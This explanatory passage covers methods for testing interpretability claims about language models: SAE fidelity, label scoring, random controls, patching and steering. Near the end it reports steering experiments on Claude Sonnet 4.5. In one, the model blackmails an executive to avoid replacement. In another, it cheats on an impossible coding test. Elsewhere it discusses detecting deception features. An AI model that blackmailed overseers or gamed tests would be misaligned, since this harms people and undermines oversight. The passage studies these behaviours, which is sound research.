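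A model with a loss of 3.0 would still score 90% on the first scale, but it would correspond to about 1/14,000 of the compute.

The compute figure also depends a lot on the assumed floor. If the irreducible loss were 1.5, the same three measurements would give about 1/21 of the compute, and if it were 1.8, they would give about 1/380. Outsiders can't do the calculation for a commercial model unless the company publishes its scaling curve. An easier improvement is to use a more reasonable baseline. If replacing the layer with its average activation gave a loss of 5 instead of 12, loss recovered would drop from 97% to 90%. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (Bussmann, Leask and colleagues, 2024) reports loss recovered against both baselines for its GPT-2 dictionaries. The best option is to publish the raw losses, so that readers can convert them however they like.

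Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream, five sixths of the way through the model, using 40 billion tokens. Only 7% of the features were dead, a much smaller share than in the Sonnet dictionaries, partly because the researchers added a training term that pushes dead features back into use. They calculated a score of 98.2%, using a zeroed layer as the baseline. But GPT-4 with the dictionary inserted performed only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

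This result means that the part of one layer's activation that the dictionary missed mattered a lot to the model's performance. It does not mean that the dictionary contained a tenth of GPT-4's concepts, because compute isn't a count of concepts and GPT-4's other layers were still running as normal. Gao and colleagues also used passages of only 64 tokens throughout, so we can learn little from the test about anything GPT-4 represents only in long conversations.

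### Copying the numbers and preserving the behaviour

Variance explained can rank dictionaries differently from both loss measures, because the parts of an activation that vary most aren't necessarily the parts later layers use. Suppose an activation has two independent parts. One swings between −3 and 3 and has no effect on the output, while the other swings between −1 and 1 and determines the next word. With a dictionary that captures only the first part, the model predicts none of the words correctly, even though the dictionary explains 90% of the variance. With one that captures only the second part, the model predicts every word correctly, although the dictionary explains only 10% of the variance.

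A milder version of this happens in real dictionaries. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. For Qwen3-1.7B, they compared dictionaries with targets of 80 and 160 active features per token. The extra features barely changed variance explained but generally brought the model's predictions closer to normal, so someone looking only at variance explained would have concluded that 80 features were enough.

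The blog post *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) describes how variance explained can mislead comparisons between models of different sizes. In the middle layers, the measure can rise with scale because the activations vary more, even while the dictionary preserves the model's behaviour less well. The post recommends behavioural measures as the main acceptance test. That seems right for any claim about what a model does, though a dictionary with a poor behavioural score can still contain some good features.

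High fidelity isn't enough either. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could have a separate feature for every possible activation. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature at a time, but we would learn nothing from it.

### The dictionaries of 2025 and 2026

Newer public releases cover many more layers than the 2024 studies did. The most extensive for a single model family is probably Gemma Scope 2, for Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, trained dictionaries for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer, with up to 256,000 features. Only four layers of each model have residual-stream dictionaries with 1 million. (The release also includes transcoders, which approximate what an MLP block computes instead of copying an activation.)

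Google DeepMind (2025) announced this as "Full coverage at scale". Coverage is full in the sense that every layer has a dictionary, but this does not show how much each dictionary captures. McDougall and colleagues report that in charts, without giving figures in the text, and the caption of the main fidelity chart names only the model with 1 billion parameters. They define their measures clearly, but they also write that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of a dictionary's quality.

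They did find that inserting a residual-stream dictionary damaged predictions more than inserting one for MLP or attention outputs, even though all three explained about the same share of variance. In Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues found a different order, with the attention dictionaries doing worst. A fidelity score for one part of one model is therefore a poor guide to the scores for other parts or other models.

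Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, released dictionaries for every layer of seven models with up to 35 billion parameters. Almost all the dictionaries have a negligible number of dead features, but the team reports no fidelity figure in its account of the training. The team also excluded extremely large activations from the training. These occur mostly on the first token of a text, and the dictionaries never learned to describe them.

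The largest model in this group is DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion parameters. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* presented the first public dictionaries for a model of that size. One was trained on general reasoning and the other on mathematics. The file names in Goodfire's *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37* suggest that both come from layer 37.

| Model | Layers covered | Features in the widest dictionary | Fidelity |
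|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet (Templeton and colleagues) | One | 34 million, about 12 million of them working | At least 65% of variance |
| GPT-4 (Gao and colleagues) | One | 16 million, 93% of them working | Equal to 10% of training compute |
| Gemma 3 27B (McDougall and colleagues) | All | 1 million, at four layers | Charts only |
| Qwen3.5-27B (Qwen Team) | All | About 80,000 | No figure in the account of training |

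The newer suites cover more, but their dictionaries contain fewer features. The comparison with GPT-4 isn't quite fair, since Gao and colleagues found that smaller models need smaller dictionaries to reach the same error. The same finding implies that larger models need larger dictionaries, which would make this harder to do for a flagship model of 2026.

### What stays outside the dictionary

The difference x − x̂ is the residue, the part of the activation that no feature accounts for. It may contain rare concepts that a bigger dictionary would find, concepts spread over several layers, or information that isn't represented as directions. Attribution graphs include it as "error nodes" so that it isn't left out.

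Researchers have had limited success in shrinking a dictionary's error. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes work on the nonlinear part of the error, which a linear formula can't predict from the activation. A better procedure for choosing the active features reduced this part very slightly, and using the output of dictionaries from earlier layers reduced it more. McDougall and colleagues still list as an open problem measuring how much dictionaries miss and how much this matters in practice.

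A paper can't claim to have found all of a model's concepts if its feature dictionary leaves a residue, meaning activity in the model that the dictionary doesn't capture. The residue matters even more for reassuring claims. If no feature for deceiving the user is active, the model may still be representing deception in the residue.

### Splitting, absorption and the luck of the start

Even the part of a model that a dictionary captures has no single correct division into features. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest, with the features becoming more specific as the dictionaries grew. Because of this pattern, called feature splitting, the number of features doesn't equal the number of concepts, and switching off one San Francisco feature in the largest dictionary could leave the other ten active.

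Larger dictionaries add new features as well as splitting old ones into finer pieces. The two larger Sonnet dictionaries had a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest. *Llama Scope* (2024), a set of 256 dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B, likewise found that splitting reveals new features. The list of concepts therefore depends on how large a dictionary the researchers could train. Templeton and colleagues warned that some of their results might have changed if training had grouped the fine-grained concepts about AI or dishonesty differently.

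Absorption is harder to notice. For example, a dictionary might have a general feature for weapons and a specific one for grenades. Every grenade is a weapon, so an accurate description of a sentence about grenades would use both features. If each has strength 1 and their directions are at right angles, the sparsity penalty is 2. Training can reduce this penalty by adding the weapon direction to the grenade feature. The combined direction has length √2, so the grenade feature alone can represent both concepts with a penalty of 1.41 and no reconstruction error. The weapons feature then doesn't activate on grenades.

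A feature might respond to guns, knives and bombs but not to grenades. Someone who inspected it would probably label it a weapons feature, but an alarm based on it would miss every grenade. Reconstruction error can be low despite this gap. He and colleagues suspect that splitting and absorption explain why their attention dictionaries with 65,000 features preserved predictions less reliably than those with 16,000. McDougall and colleagues used Matryoshka training, which requires the first features in the dictionary to give a decent reconstruction by themselves. This encourages general features to stay general, but the researchers leave open whether it solves splitting.

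The features in a dictionary also depend on chance. Training starts from random numbers, and many different dictionaries reach nearly the same training loss, so a second run can produce different features. *Aligned Training* (2026), which proposes a way to make features more stable, cites earlier work showing that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. Barez and colleagues also list this instability among the method's known failures.

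A feature that appears in only one run may still be real, because two runs can find different real concepts if the model has far more of them than the dictionary has room for. But the claim that the model has a concept of X is much safer when the feature reappears in a run from another random start. If it doesn't reappear, it is hard to defend the broader claim that the dictionary's features are the model's concepts. Gemma Scope 2 includes versions from different random starts for one combination of width and sparsity in each set of its widest dictionaries, so anyone can run this comparison for Gemma 3.

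### What to ask for

A reader evaluating a claim about a model's "concepts" can first check which layers the dictionary covers and at which positions in each layer, then check its fidelity. Readers can interpret a figure such as "97% faithful" only if the developer also gives the normal loss, the loss with the dictionary inserted, and the baseline loss. If the claim concerns a path through several layers, the relevant test is to insert the dictionaries at all of those layers together, because their errors can add up.

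The last question is what share of the features anyone has examined. Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons, using Claude 3 Opus to explain each one and predict its activity. In a dictionary of a million features, 100 features are 0.01%. A small random sample can be enough to support a claim about most features. If 90 out of 100 are interpretable, the true share is probably between 83% and 94%. But a small sample is unlikely to find rare features. If one feature in 100,000 concerned hiding something from the user, a dictionary with 12 million working features would contain about 120 of them, and a random sample of 100 would have about a 0.1% chance of including any of them.

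Developers can search for such features much more efficiently with well-chosen prompts. The Golden Gate Bridge feature and the other well-known examples from Sonnet are also selected cases, and Templeton and colleagues say they picked their first examples for their straightforward interpretations. A developer who reports features like these should say how many candidates they looked at and how they chose them.

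## Testing the labels given to features and neurons

When a company reports a "deception feature", a person or a language model chose that label after reading texts that activated the feature. The label can be wrong even if the dictionary reconstructs the model's activations well. Labels for single neurons can also be wrong, which is relevant to the claim in Cammarata's essay for Goodfire that researchers can now understand most neurons.

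### How a feature gets its name

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version of the usual procedure for labelling features. They ran 10 million tokens of text through a model and recorded where each feature fired (had a strength above zero). For each feature, they gave 40 passages of 32 tokens to Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B, with the tokens where the feature fired marked and its strengths listed, and asked Llama to describe the pattern. One feature fired on phrases such as "circle back" and "forced to retreat". Llama described the pattern as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return. Labelling a million features this way would cost about $200.

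A feature's label depends on which passages the labelling model sees. Researchers often show it only those where the feature fires most strongly. Paulo and colleagues found that this gives concise, specific labels that fit the strongest passages but not the weaker ones. Sampling from the whole range of strengths gave labels that fit the weaker passages better, though some were too broad to mean much. They also expect poor labels for features that track something over a long stretch of text, because the 32-token passages are too short to show it.

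More recent work uses AI agents. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), an agent proposes hypotheses about what a feature responds to, then refines and ranks them by running code. This is closer to how a careful person would work. But a label that an agent has repeatedly adjusted to fit one set of texts may not fit others, so the final score has to come from texts the agent has never used.

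### What the scores leave out

To score a label, researchers give it to another language model, the judge, together with passages that the labelling model hasn't seen. There are three common tests:

- In detection, the judge says whether the feature will fire anywhere in a passage.
- In fuzzing, the researchers mark some tokens in each passage, and the judge says whether those are the tokens on which the feature fired.
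- In simulation, the judge predicts how strongly the feature fires on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

Simulation dates from 2023, when researchers used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2. It is expensive. With Llama 70B as the judge, Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features would cost $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing and at least $3,600 by simulation. The cheaper tests are not obviously worse. When people rated 81 labels, their ratings correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

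Detection doesn't test whether the label identifies the right word. Fuzzing does, but a label that names the word and ignores its context can still score well. Simulation can give a high score to a label that misses nearly all the weak activations, even though it requires a prediction at every token and so seems the most demanding of the three. Suppose that in 100 tokens a feature fires at strength 10 on five tokens, at strength 1 on 20 others, and not at all on the other 75. A label that covers only the five strong tokens leads the judge to predict 10 for those and zero for everything else. The correlation between the predicted and actual strengths is 0.98, although the label is wrong about 20 of the 25 tokens on which the feature fires.

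Detection can catch this if the test includes weak activations. Paulo and colleagues therefore took ten passages from each tenth of the range of activation strengths, and found that labels written from the passages with the strongest activations lost accuracy fastest at the weak end.

Cases where the concept is present but the feature doesn't fire are harder to notice. The previous section described a feature that fires on guns, knives and bombs but, because of absorption, not on grenades. A detection test of the label "weapons" would use passages where the feature fires, which are about guns and knives, and random passages where it doesn't, which are about football or tax returns. Hardly any random passage mentions a grenade, so the judge gets nearly every passage right and the label appears accurate.

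*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) proposes a test for such missed activations. A language model reads 15 passages on which a feature fires and writes new ones like them, and the score is the share of new passages on which the feature also fires. Some features scored low even though their top passages were easy to interpret. The test assumes that the new passages share the property that matters, which the researchers checked with human raters. It might still miss the feature's failure to fire on grenades, since the model writes its passages from examples about guns and knives. Passages written from the label "weapons" would be more likely to include grenades.

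### Why 95% accuracy can mean 2%

A typical feature is silent almost all the time. Paulo and colleagues put the share of passages on which one fires at less than 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. Take a feature that fires more often than that, on 1 passage in 1,000, and a judge that is right 95% of the time, both where the feature fires and where it is silent. In 100,000 passages:

- The feature fires on 100, and the judge flags 95 of these.
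- The feature is silent on 99,900, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of these, which is 4,995.
- The judge flags 5,090 passages in total, and the feature fires on 95 of them, or 1.9%.

About 98% of the flags are false alarms. For a feature that fires on 1 passage in 10,000, 99.8% of the flags would be false alarms.

A published score wouldn't show this, because researchers usually test labels on an artificial mix of passages. For example, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used, for each feature, 50 passages on which it fired and 50 on which it didn't. The judge in our example would score 95% on that mix too, and 95% of its flags would be right.

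Fifty silent passages are also far too few to measure how often the judge wrongly flags a silent passage. For half of its flags to be right, the judge can wrongly flag only about 1 silent passage in 1,000. A judge that makes no mistakes on 50 silent passages could still have a true error rate of almost 6%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 silent passages without a mistake.

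Some false alarms come from the judge's errors, but a label that is too broad will produce them even with a perfect judge. Suppose a feature fires only on drug dosages, which appear in 1 passage in 1,000, and its label is "medical text", which describes 20 passages in 1,000. In a test with 50 passages where the feature fires and 50 random passages where it doesn't, the judge correctly flags all of the first 50 and, on average, wrongly flags one of the others, for a score of 99%. In ordinary text, however, the feature fires on only 5% of the passages that fit the label. Someone who sees it fire can correctly conclude that the text is medical, but someone who assumes that text isn't medical whenever the feature doesn't fire will miss 95% of the medical passages. That mistake would be much more serious for a label such as "deception".

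Changing the scoring formula doesn't solve the problem if the mix of passages stays the same. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tested this on an image classifier by removing correct concept labels in one test and adding wrong ones in another, then counting how often each measure fell. In the classifier's last layer, plain accuracy never fell when correct labels were removed. Correlation did very well, falling about 99% of the time in both tests. But a version of correlation that used only the top examples and some random ones, the usual mix in simulation scoring, fell only 49% of the time when wrong labels were added, which is about what chance would give.

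### A neuron whose meaning depended on the dataset

People were finding false labels before anyone applied sparse autoencoders to large language models. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied single neurons in BERT, a Google language model from 2018. They looked at the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer. In a set of questions from the website Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described historical events. In a set of novels, they described people taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Anyone who had used only one of these datasets would have confidently given the neuron a label that didn't fit the top sentences from the other two.

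To find out how common this was, the researchers collected about 625,000 sentences from four datasets. Two annotators looked at groups of ten sentences and noted any pattern. They didn't know whether a group contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction in the activations, or sentences drawn at random. Both annotators saw a pattern in 20 of 25 groups for neurons (80%), 27 of 33 for random directions (82%) and 4 of 29 for random sentences (14%).

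The 14% shows that the annotators were finding real similarities among the top sentences, but these were just as common for random directions as for neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by the fact that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction will resemble each other. Different datasets also occupy different regions of the activation space, so each supplies its own group of similar sentences. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

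Paulo and colleagues later got a more encouraging result for dictionary features. Label scores hardly changed when they took the passages from a different dataset than the one used to train the dictionary. They compared average scores, however, so a particular feature could still get a different label from each dataset. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) includes testing on other kinds of text among the basic checks that an auditor should look for.

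### Readable features in networks that have learned nothing

Researchers can also run the whole labelling procedure on a network with random parameters. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained dictionaries on the normal models and on three kinds of random version:

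- the model as it was before any training
- the trained model with all its parameters replaced by random numbers of similar size
- the same, except that the lists of numbers for looking up tokens stayed as they were

They also made a control version by giving the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token. For each dictionary, they picked 100 features at random, had Llama 3.1 70B label them, and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while scores for the noise control were close to chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was clearer in the smallest model.

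The features help explain the result. In the random networks, one feature fired on the word "trainers", another on "tasks" and another on "Stark". A random network gives a word the same starting numbers each time it appears, so a dictionary can find a direction for that word, and a judge can easily predict when the feature will fire. In the noise control, the word's numbers change each time, and the scores fall sharply.

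So the labels in the random networks could correctly describe when a feature fires. The experiment shows that a label's high score isn't enough to conclude that the model learned the concept. As Heap and colleagues say, it doesn't show that the features of trained models are meaningless. They also measured how many different tokens each feature responded to. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these also had good labels. The random networks mostly produced features that responded to one or a few tokens. A company that wants to show its model learned an abstract concept should therefore report a feature that fires on many different wordings of the same idea, and show that a random copy of the model has no comparable feature.

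Korznikov and colleagues randomised the dictionary rather than the model. They trained dictionaries on Google's Gemma 2 2B in which each feature's direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with a random starting point. The labels for these features scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for normal dictionaries. However, the constraint left a lot of room for learning, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a direction can satisfy it and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction that training prefers. In a stricter control, they randomised and froze the half of the autoencoder that determines when features fire, and only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Normal dictionaries clearly beat this control, so the result is best read as evidence that a score near 0.9 is easier to get than it looks.

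### Dead salmon and lucky features

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran the standard analysis of the time. The results appeared to show brain regions responding to the people's emotions. A scan contains thousands of small regions, and if researchers test every one without adjusting for the number of tests, some will seem to respond by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the mistake with 300 film reviews and a BERT model with random weights, and finds many apparent links between the model's activations and whether a review is positive.

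Such luck is almost certain in a large dictionary. Suppose someone looks for a deception feature using ten deceptive and ten honest prompts, and each feature has a one-half chance of firing on any prompt, whatever its content. The chance that a particular feature fires on exactly the ten deceptive prompts is 1 in 2^20, or about 1 in a million. In a dictionary with 12 million working features, about 11 would match by chance. Real features fire much less often and are not independent, so the actual number will differ, but a perfect match on 20 prompts is weak evidence if the feature was picked as the best of 12 million. Testing the matching features on 20 new prompts takes little work, and the chance that any of the 11 lucky ones separates those perfectly too is about 1 in 90,000.

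*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends comparing a finding with the same analysis on random networks:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

The result is a p-value, an estimate of how often a network with nothing to find would do at least this well. If 3 of 100 random networks match the real one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. In one experiment, the researchers trained probes to recognise positive and negative film reviews from the activations of the real BERT. The probes did much better than guessing in every layer, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those on 100 random versions of BERT in any layer. When the task was to identify parts of speech, probes did better on the middle layers of the real model than on those of the random ones.

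A model may contain the information even if it fails to beat the random networks. Words such as "awful" reveal a review's sentiment, for example, and they survive a pass through random layers. Another experiment used place names and Pythia-160M to separate what the words contribute from what the layers add. Its random versions kept the trained model's embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before the first layer. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. That figure fell to about 38% after the random layers and rose slightly after the trained ones. The trained layers had therefore learned something about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

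### Statistical patterns and real things

In *Reify This*, Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026) make a more general objection to interpretability research, accusing it of reification, which means treating an abstraction as if it were a tangible thing. They compare it with early intelligence testing. Psychologists such as Charles Spearman used factor analysis, a method that summarises the correlations among many variables with a few underlying ones, and took the main factor in people's test scores to be a real thing called intelligence. But the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould pointed out that factor analysis will find a factor in any data. Weatherby and colleagues give oak trees, boat speeds, cat whiskers and film reviews as examples. They also cite the psychologist Paul Meehl's observation that everything correlates with everything in human activities, so even some meaningless factors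 will pass significance tests.

Training a sparse autoencoder always produces a dictionary of features, and a language model will almost always produce a label for a feature when asked. An experiment by Korznikov and colleagues shows that the dictionary can be wrong even when it fits the data. They made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some used much more often than others, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the best recovered 43%.

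Testing a label on new text answers part of the objection. If a label written from one set of texts predicts where the feature fires in texts from other sources, where it fires at its normal low rate, the label describes a real regularity in the network. A pattern that existed only in the original texts would fail this test. If the label also predicts better than labels from randomized copies of the network, the regularity probably depends on something the model learned.

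Predicting when a feature fires doesn't show that the feature is one of the units the model works with. Spearman's general factor of intelligence also predicts how people will do on tests they haven't taken yet, and researchers still disagree about whether it corresponds to anything real. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that a good label score shows that the description predicts firing on held-out text, but doesn't establish what the feature causes or rule out other descriptions. Researchers can go further than Spearman could, because they can change a feature inside the network and see what the model does.

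Weatherby and colleagues quote Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, who said at the May 2026 launch of a papal encyclical on AI that researchers find internal states in AI systems that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease". Label scores alone would support only the much smaller claim that some features fire on text about joy or fear. "Functionally" implies that these states do something in the model, and label scores don't measure that.

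## Testing whether a feature causes what the model does

A feature can fire exactly where its label predicts and still make no difference to the output. Changing the feature while the model runs tests whether it has an effect, which is evidence from intervention, the second rung of the causal ladder. But the output can change for reasons unrelated to the concept on the label.

### Ablation, patching and steering

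In ablation, researchers run the model on a prompt, replace one activation with zero or with its average over many texts, let the later layers continue, and compare the output with that of an ordinary run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, slightly prefer the average because zero has no special meaning for an activation. Either replacement can remove several pieces of information at once. When a model reads "The Colosseum is in", a single activation may carry the information that the text is English, that it states a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Losing any of these could stop the model from answering "Rome".

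Activation patching is more selective because it changes only what differs between two prompts. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the researchers save its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it reads "The Colosseum is in" and they record the output.
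3. In the patched run, it reads the Colosseum prompt again, but with one activation replaced by the saved one.

If the model now answers "Paris", the activation carried something about which landmark it was. Researchers usually measure the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome" and put the three results on a common scale:

patching effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

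Say the difference is 4 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 1.2 in the patched run. The effect is (1.2 + 3) / (4 + 3) = 0.6, so the patch restored 60% of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs.

A patch that broke the model so that it scored both cities equally would get (0 + 3) / 7 = 0.43 without restoring anything. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking each answer separately, to see whether "Paris" became more likely or "Rome" only became less likely. They still trust score differences more than probabilities, because adding 2 to a token's score can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

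In steering, researchers add a vector to the residual stream while the model writes. They often get the vector by averaging activations over texts that involve a concept and subtracting the average over other texts. They choose the layers, token positions and strength, then sample many answers and count how often the behaviour being tested occurs. A negative strength subtracts the vector instead of adding it.

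### Necessary and sufficient

Patching works in both directions. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the original was necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda use a made-up circuit, in which component C reads from A and B, to show that neither implies the other:

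| Circuit | Restore only A in the corrupted run | Corrupt only A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | Nothing changes | The behaviour breaks |
| C needs either A or B | The behaviour returns | Nothing changes |

If a company switches off a "deception feature" and the model deceives as often as before, the feature may still contribute to deception, because another mechanism may be enough to produce it alone. If adding the feature makes the model deceive, the deception that occurs without this intervention may still have a different cause.

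Sufficiency also depends on what the rest of the model has already computed. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuits, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone recovers the answer because its clean value already includes the information the head copied, even though the head is just as necessary. Findings of sufficiency and necessity also apply only to the difference between the prompts. Swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in a prompt ending "is the leader of" can reveal components that distinguish the two leaders, but not components that make the answer a country.

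### When other components compensate

The backup heads in GPT-2 small are a real case of "either A or B", so ablating the name movers makes them look less important than they are. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which other components made up for about 70% of a lost contribution. At that rate, ablating a component that normally adds 2.0 to the correct answer's score would lower the score by only 0.6. A drop of that size is usually still visible, but a smaller effect could become too small to distinguish from noise.

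One control is to hold the later components at their normal values during the ablation, so that they can't compensate. Another is to ablate the suspected backup components at the same time. Path patching, which lets a change reach only one chosen later component, can separate a direct effect from one that passes through other components.

### Activations outside their normal range

An intervention can put the model in a state that no text would produce. Zero ablation does this by construction, according to *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training. Some older patching studies corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the numbers that represent its key words. Zhang and Nanda compared this method with replacing one landmark in the prompt with another. In GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of patching the MLP layers was two to five times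 as high with noise as with the replacement. In GPT-2 small, noise made a head that helps with the name task look harmful. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's usual workings, though they don't call the noise results illusory.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes "hidden pathways", parts of a network that are inactive on natural inputs but can be activated by an intervention. The model then produces the expected behaviour in a way it never normally would. An intervention can also push an activation outside its normal range without harm, if later layers ignore the directions in which it changed. It is hard to tell which has happened because nobody knows which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out.

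The basic control for steering is a random vector of equal length, which disturbs the activations by the same amount. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) used this control on models that process both images and text. Adding an emotion vector raised the probability of the matching emotion and, on average, lowered that of the others. Random vectors and vectors at right angles to the emotion vectors did not reproduce this pattern. The random vectors did have some effect, but the test is whether the effect is selective.

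A random vector is a fairly weak control because it seldom lines up with anything the model uses. A vector for a related concept is a stronger one. If the "angry" and "desperate" vectors had the same effect at every strength, it would be hard to attribute the effect to desperation.

### Choosing the strength afterwards

Steering gives researchers many chances to find an effect. Suppose a behaviour occurs 20% of the time and a vector has no effect on it. If researchers sample 50 answers at each of ten strengths, there is a 47% chance that at least one strength shows a rate of 30% or more. If they try five such vectors, the chance is 96%.

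Reporting the full dose-response curve, meaning the rate at every strength tested, makes this kind of luck much easier to see. A real effect should usually grow over some range of strengths and reverse when the sign of the strength is reversed. Researchers can also choose the vector, layer and strength on one set of prompts and report the result on held-out prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends held-out prompts for patching too, along with patches of unrelated states, which should have no effect.

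Steering can also reduce a behaviour by making the model less capable overall. If a vector cuts cheating on programming tasks from 30% to zero, the model may have become more honest, or it may no longer be able to write a program that cheats. To tell which, researchers need to test the model, steered at the same strength, on ordinary programming, mathematics and other tasks unrelated to cheating.

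### The subspace-patching illusion

Researchers often patch a single direction in an activation instead of the whole activation, hoping to isolate one concept. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can succeed even if the model doesn't use that direction.

For example, an activation might consist of two numbers, (1, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 0) on prompt B. If later layers use only the second number, patching the whole activation from A into B doesn't change the output, because the second number is 0 on both prompts.

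We now patch only along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. The two activations differ by √2 along this direction, so the patch adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1) to B's activation, which becomes (0, 1). The second number is now 1, so the output changes. The diagonal combines a "disconnected" direction, which distinguishes the prompts but doesn't affect the output, with a "dormant" one, which could affect the output but normally doesn't vary.

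Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small. A direction in one MLP layer seemed to encode the position of the names, although that layer contributes almost nothing to the task. Patching the direction reduced the score difference between the names by 46.7%, while patching the entire layer increased it by 8%.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet this definition of an illusion. They attribute the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues themselves discuss another reading of the toy example, in which the model has two real pathways that cancel out, because patching the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, sets the second number to −1. They think this is unlikely in practice,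 because such pairs would have to exist in every MLP layer between two components that communicate.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) offer a way to measure these effects in *Whose Effect Is It?*, though they don't settle what to call them. They compare each learned direction with the whole activation, patched at the same place without any training. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect, as the other diagonal does in the toy example.

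A learned direction often has a larger effect than a full replacement. On film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained to change the answer as much as possible moved the final answer 2.98 times as far as replacing the entire input did. At one word in layer 10, the learned direction had 8.5 times the effect of patching the whole activation. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the whole-activation effect, most of the excess disappeared.

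Anyone who reports a learned direction can also report this ratio. If patching the whole activation has no effect, the direction's success isn't evidence that the model uses that location for the concept. The measurements come from models of up to 32 billion parameters that had not been trained as assistants. They cover only patching, so the figures don't carry over to steering.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

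*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) is Anthropic's main published evidence that the emotion-like states Chris Olah spoke of affect a model's behavior. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words and told it never to use the word itself. For each emotion, they averaged the residual stream over its stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They then removed the main patterns of variation found in neutral dialogues.

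The vectors also responded to emotional content in other texts. For example, when prompts differed only in the dose of Tylenol a user mentioned, the "terrified" vector was more active in late layers if the dose was dangerous.

In the first steering experiment, Sonnet chose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess. They then steered on the words describing half of the activities and left the other half alone. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons with an equal rival would now win about 77% of them with "blissful" or 15% with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the steering effect correlated strongly (0.85) with how well each vector's activation without steering had predicted Sonnet's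 preferences. This is a good check because a general disturbance wouldn't produce a different, predictable effect for each vector. But the vectors were large, at half the typical length of the activations they were added to.

The experiments on misbehaviour used much smaller pushes. In one scenario, Sonnet plays an email assistant that learns it will be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. In another, it has to write a function for adding up a list, and the speed test is impossible to pass honestly. At 5% of the typical activation length, steering had these effects:

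| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
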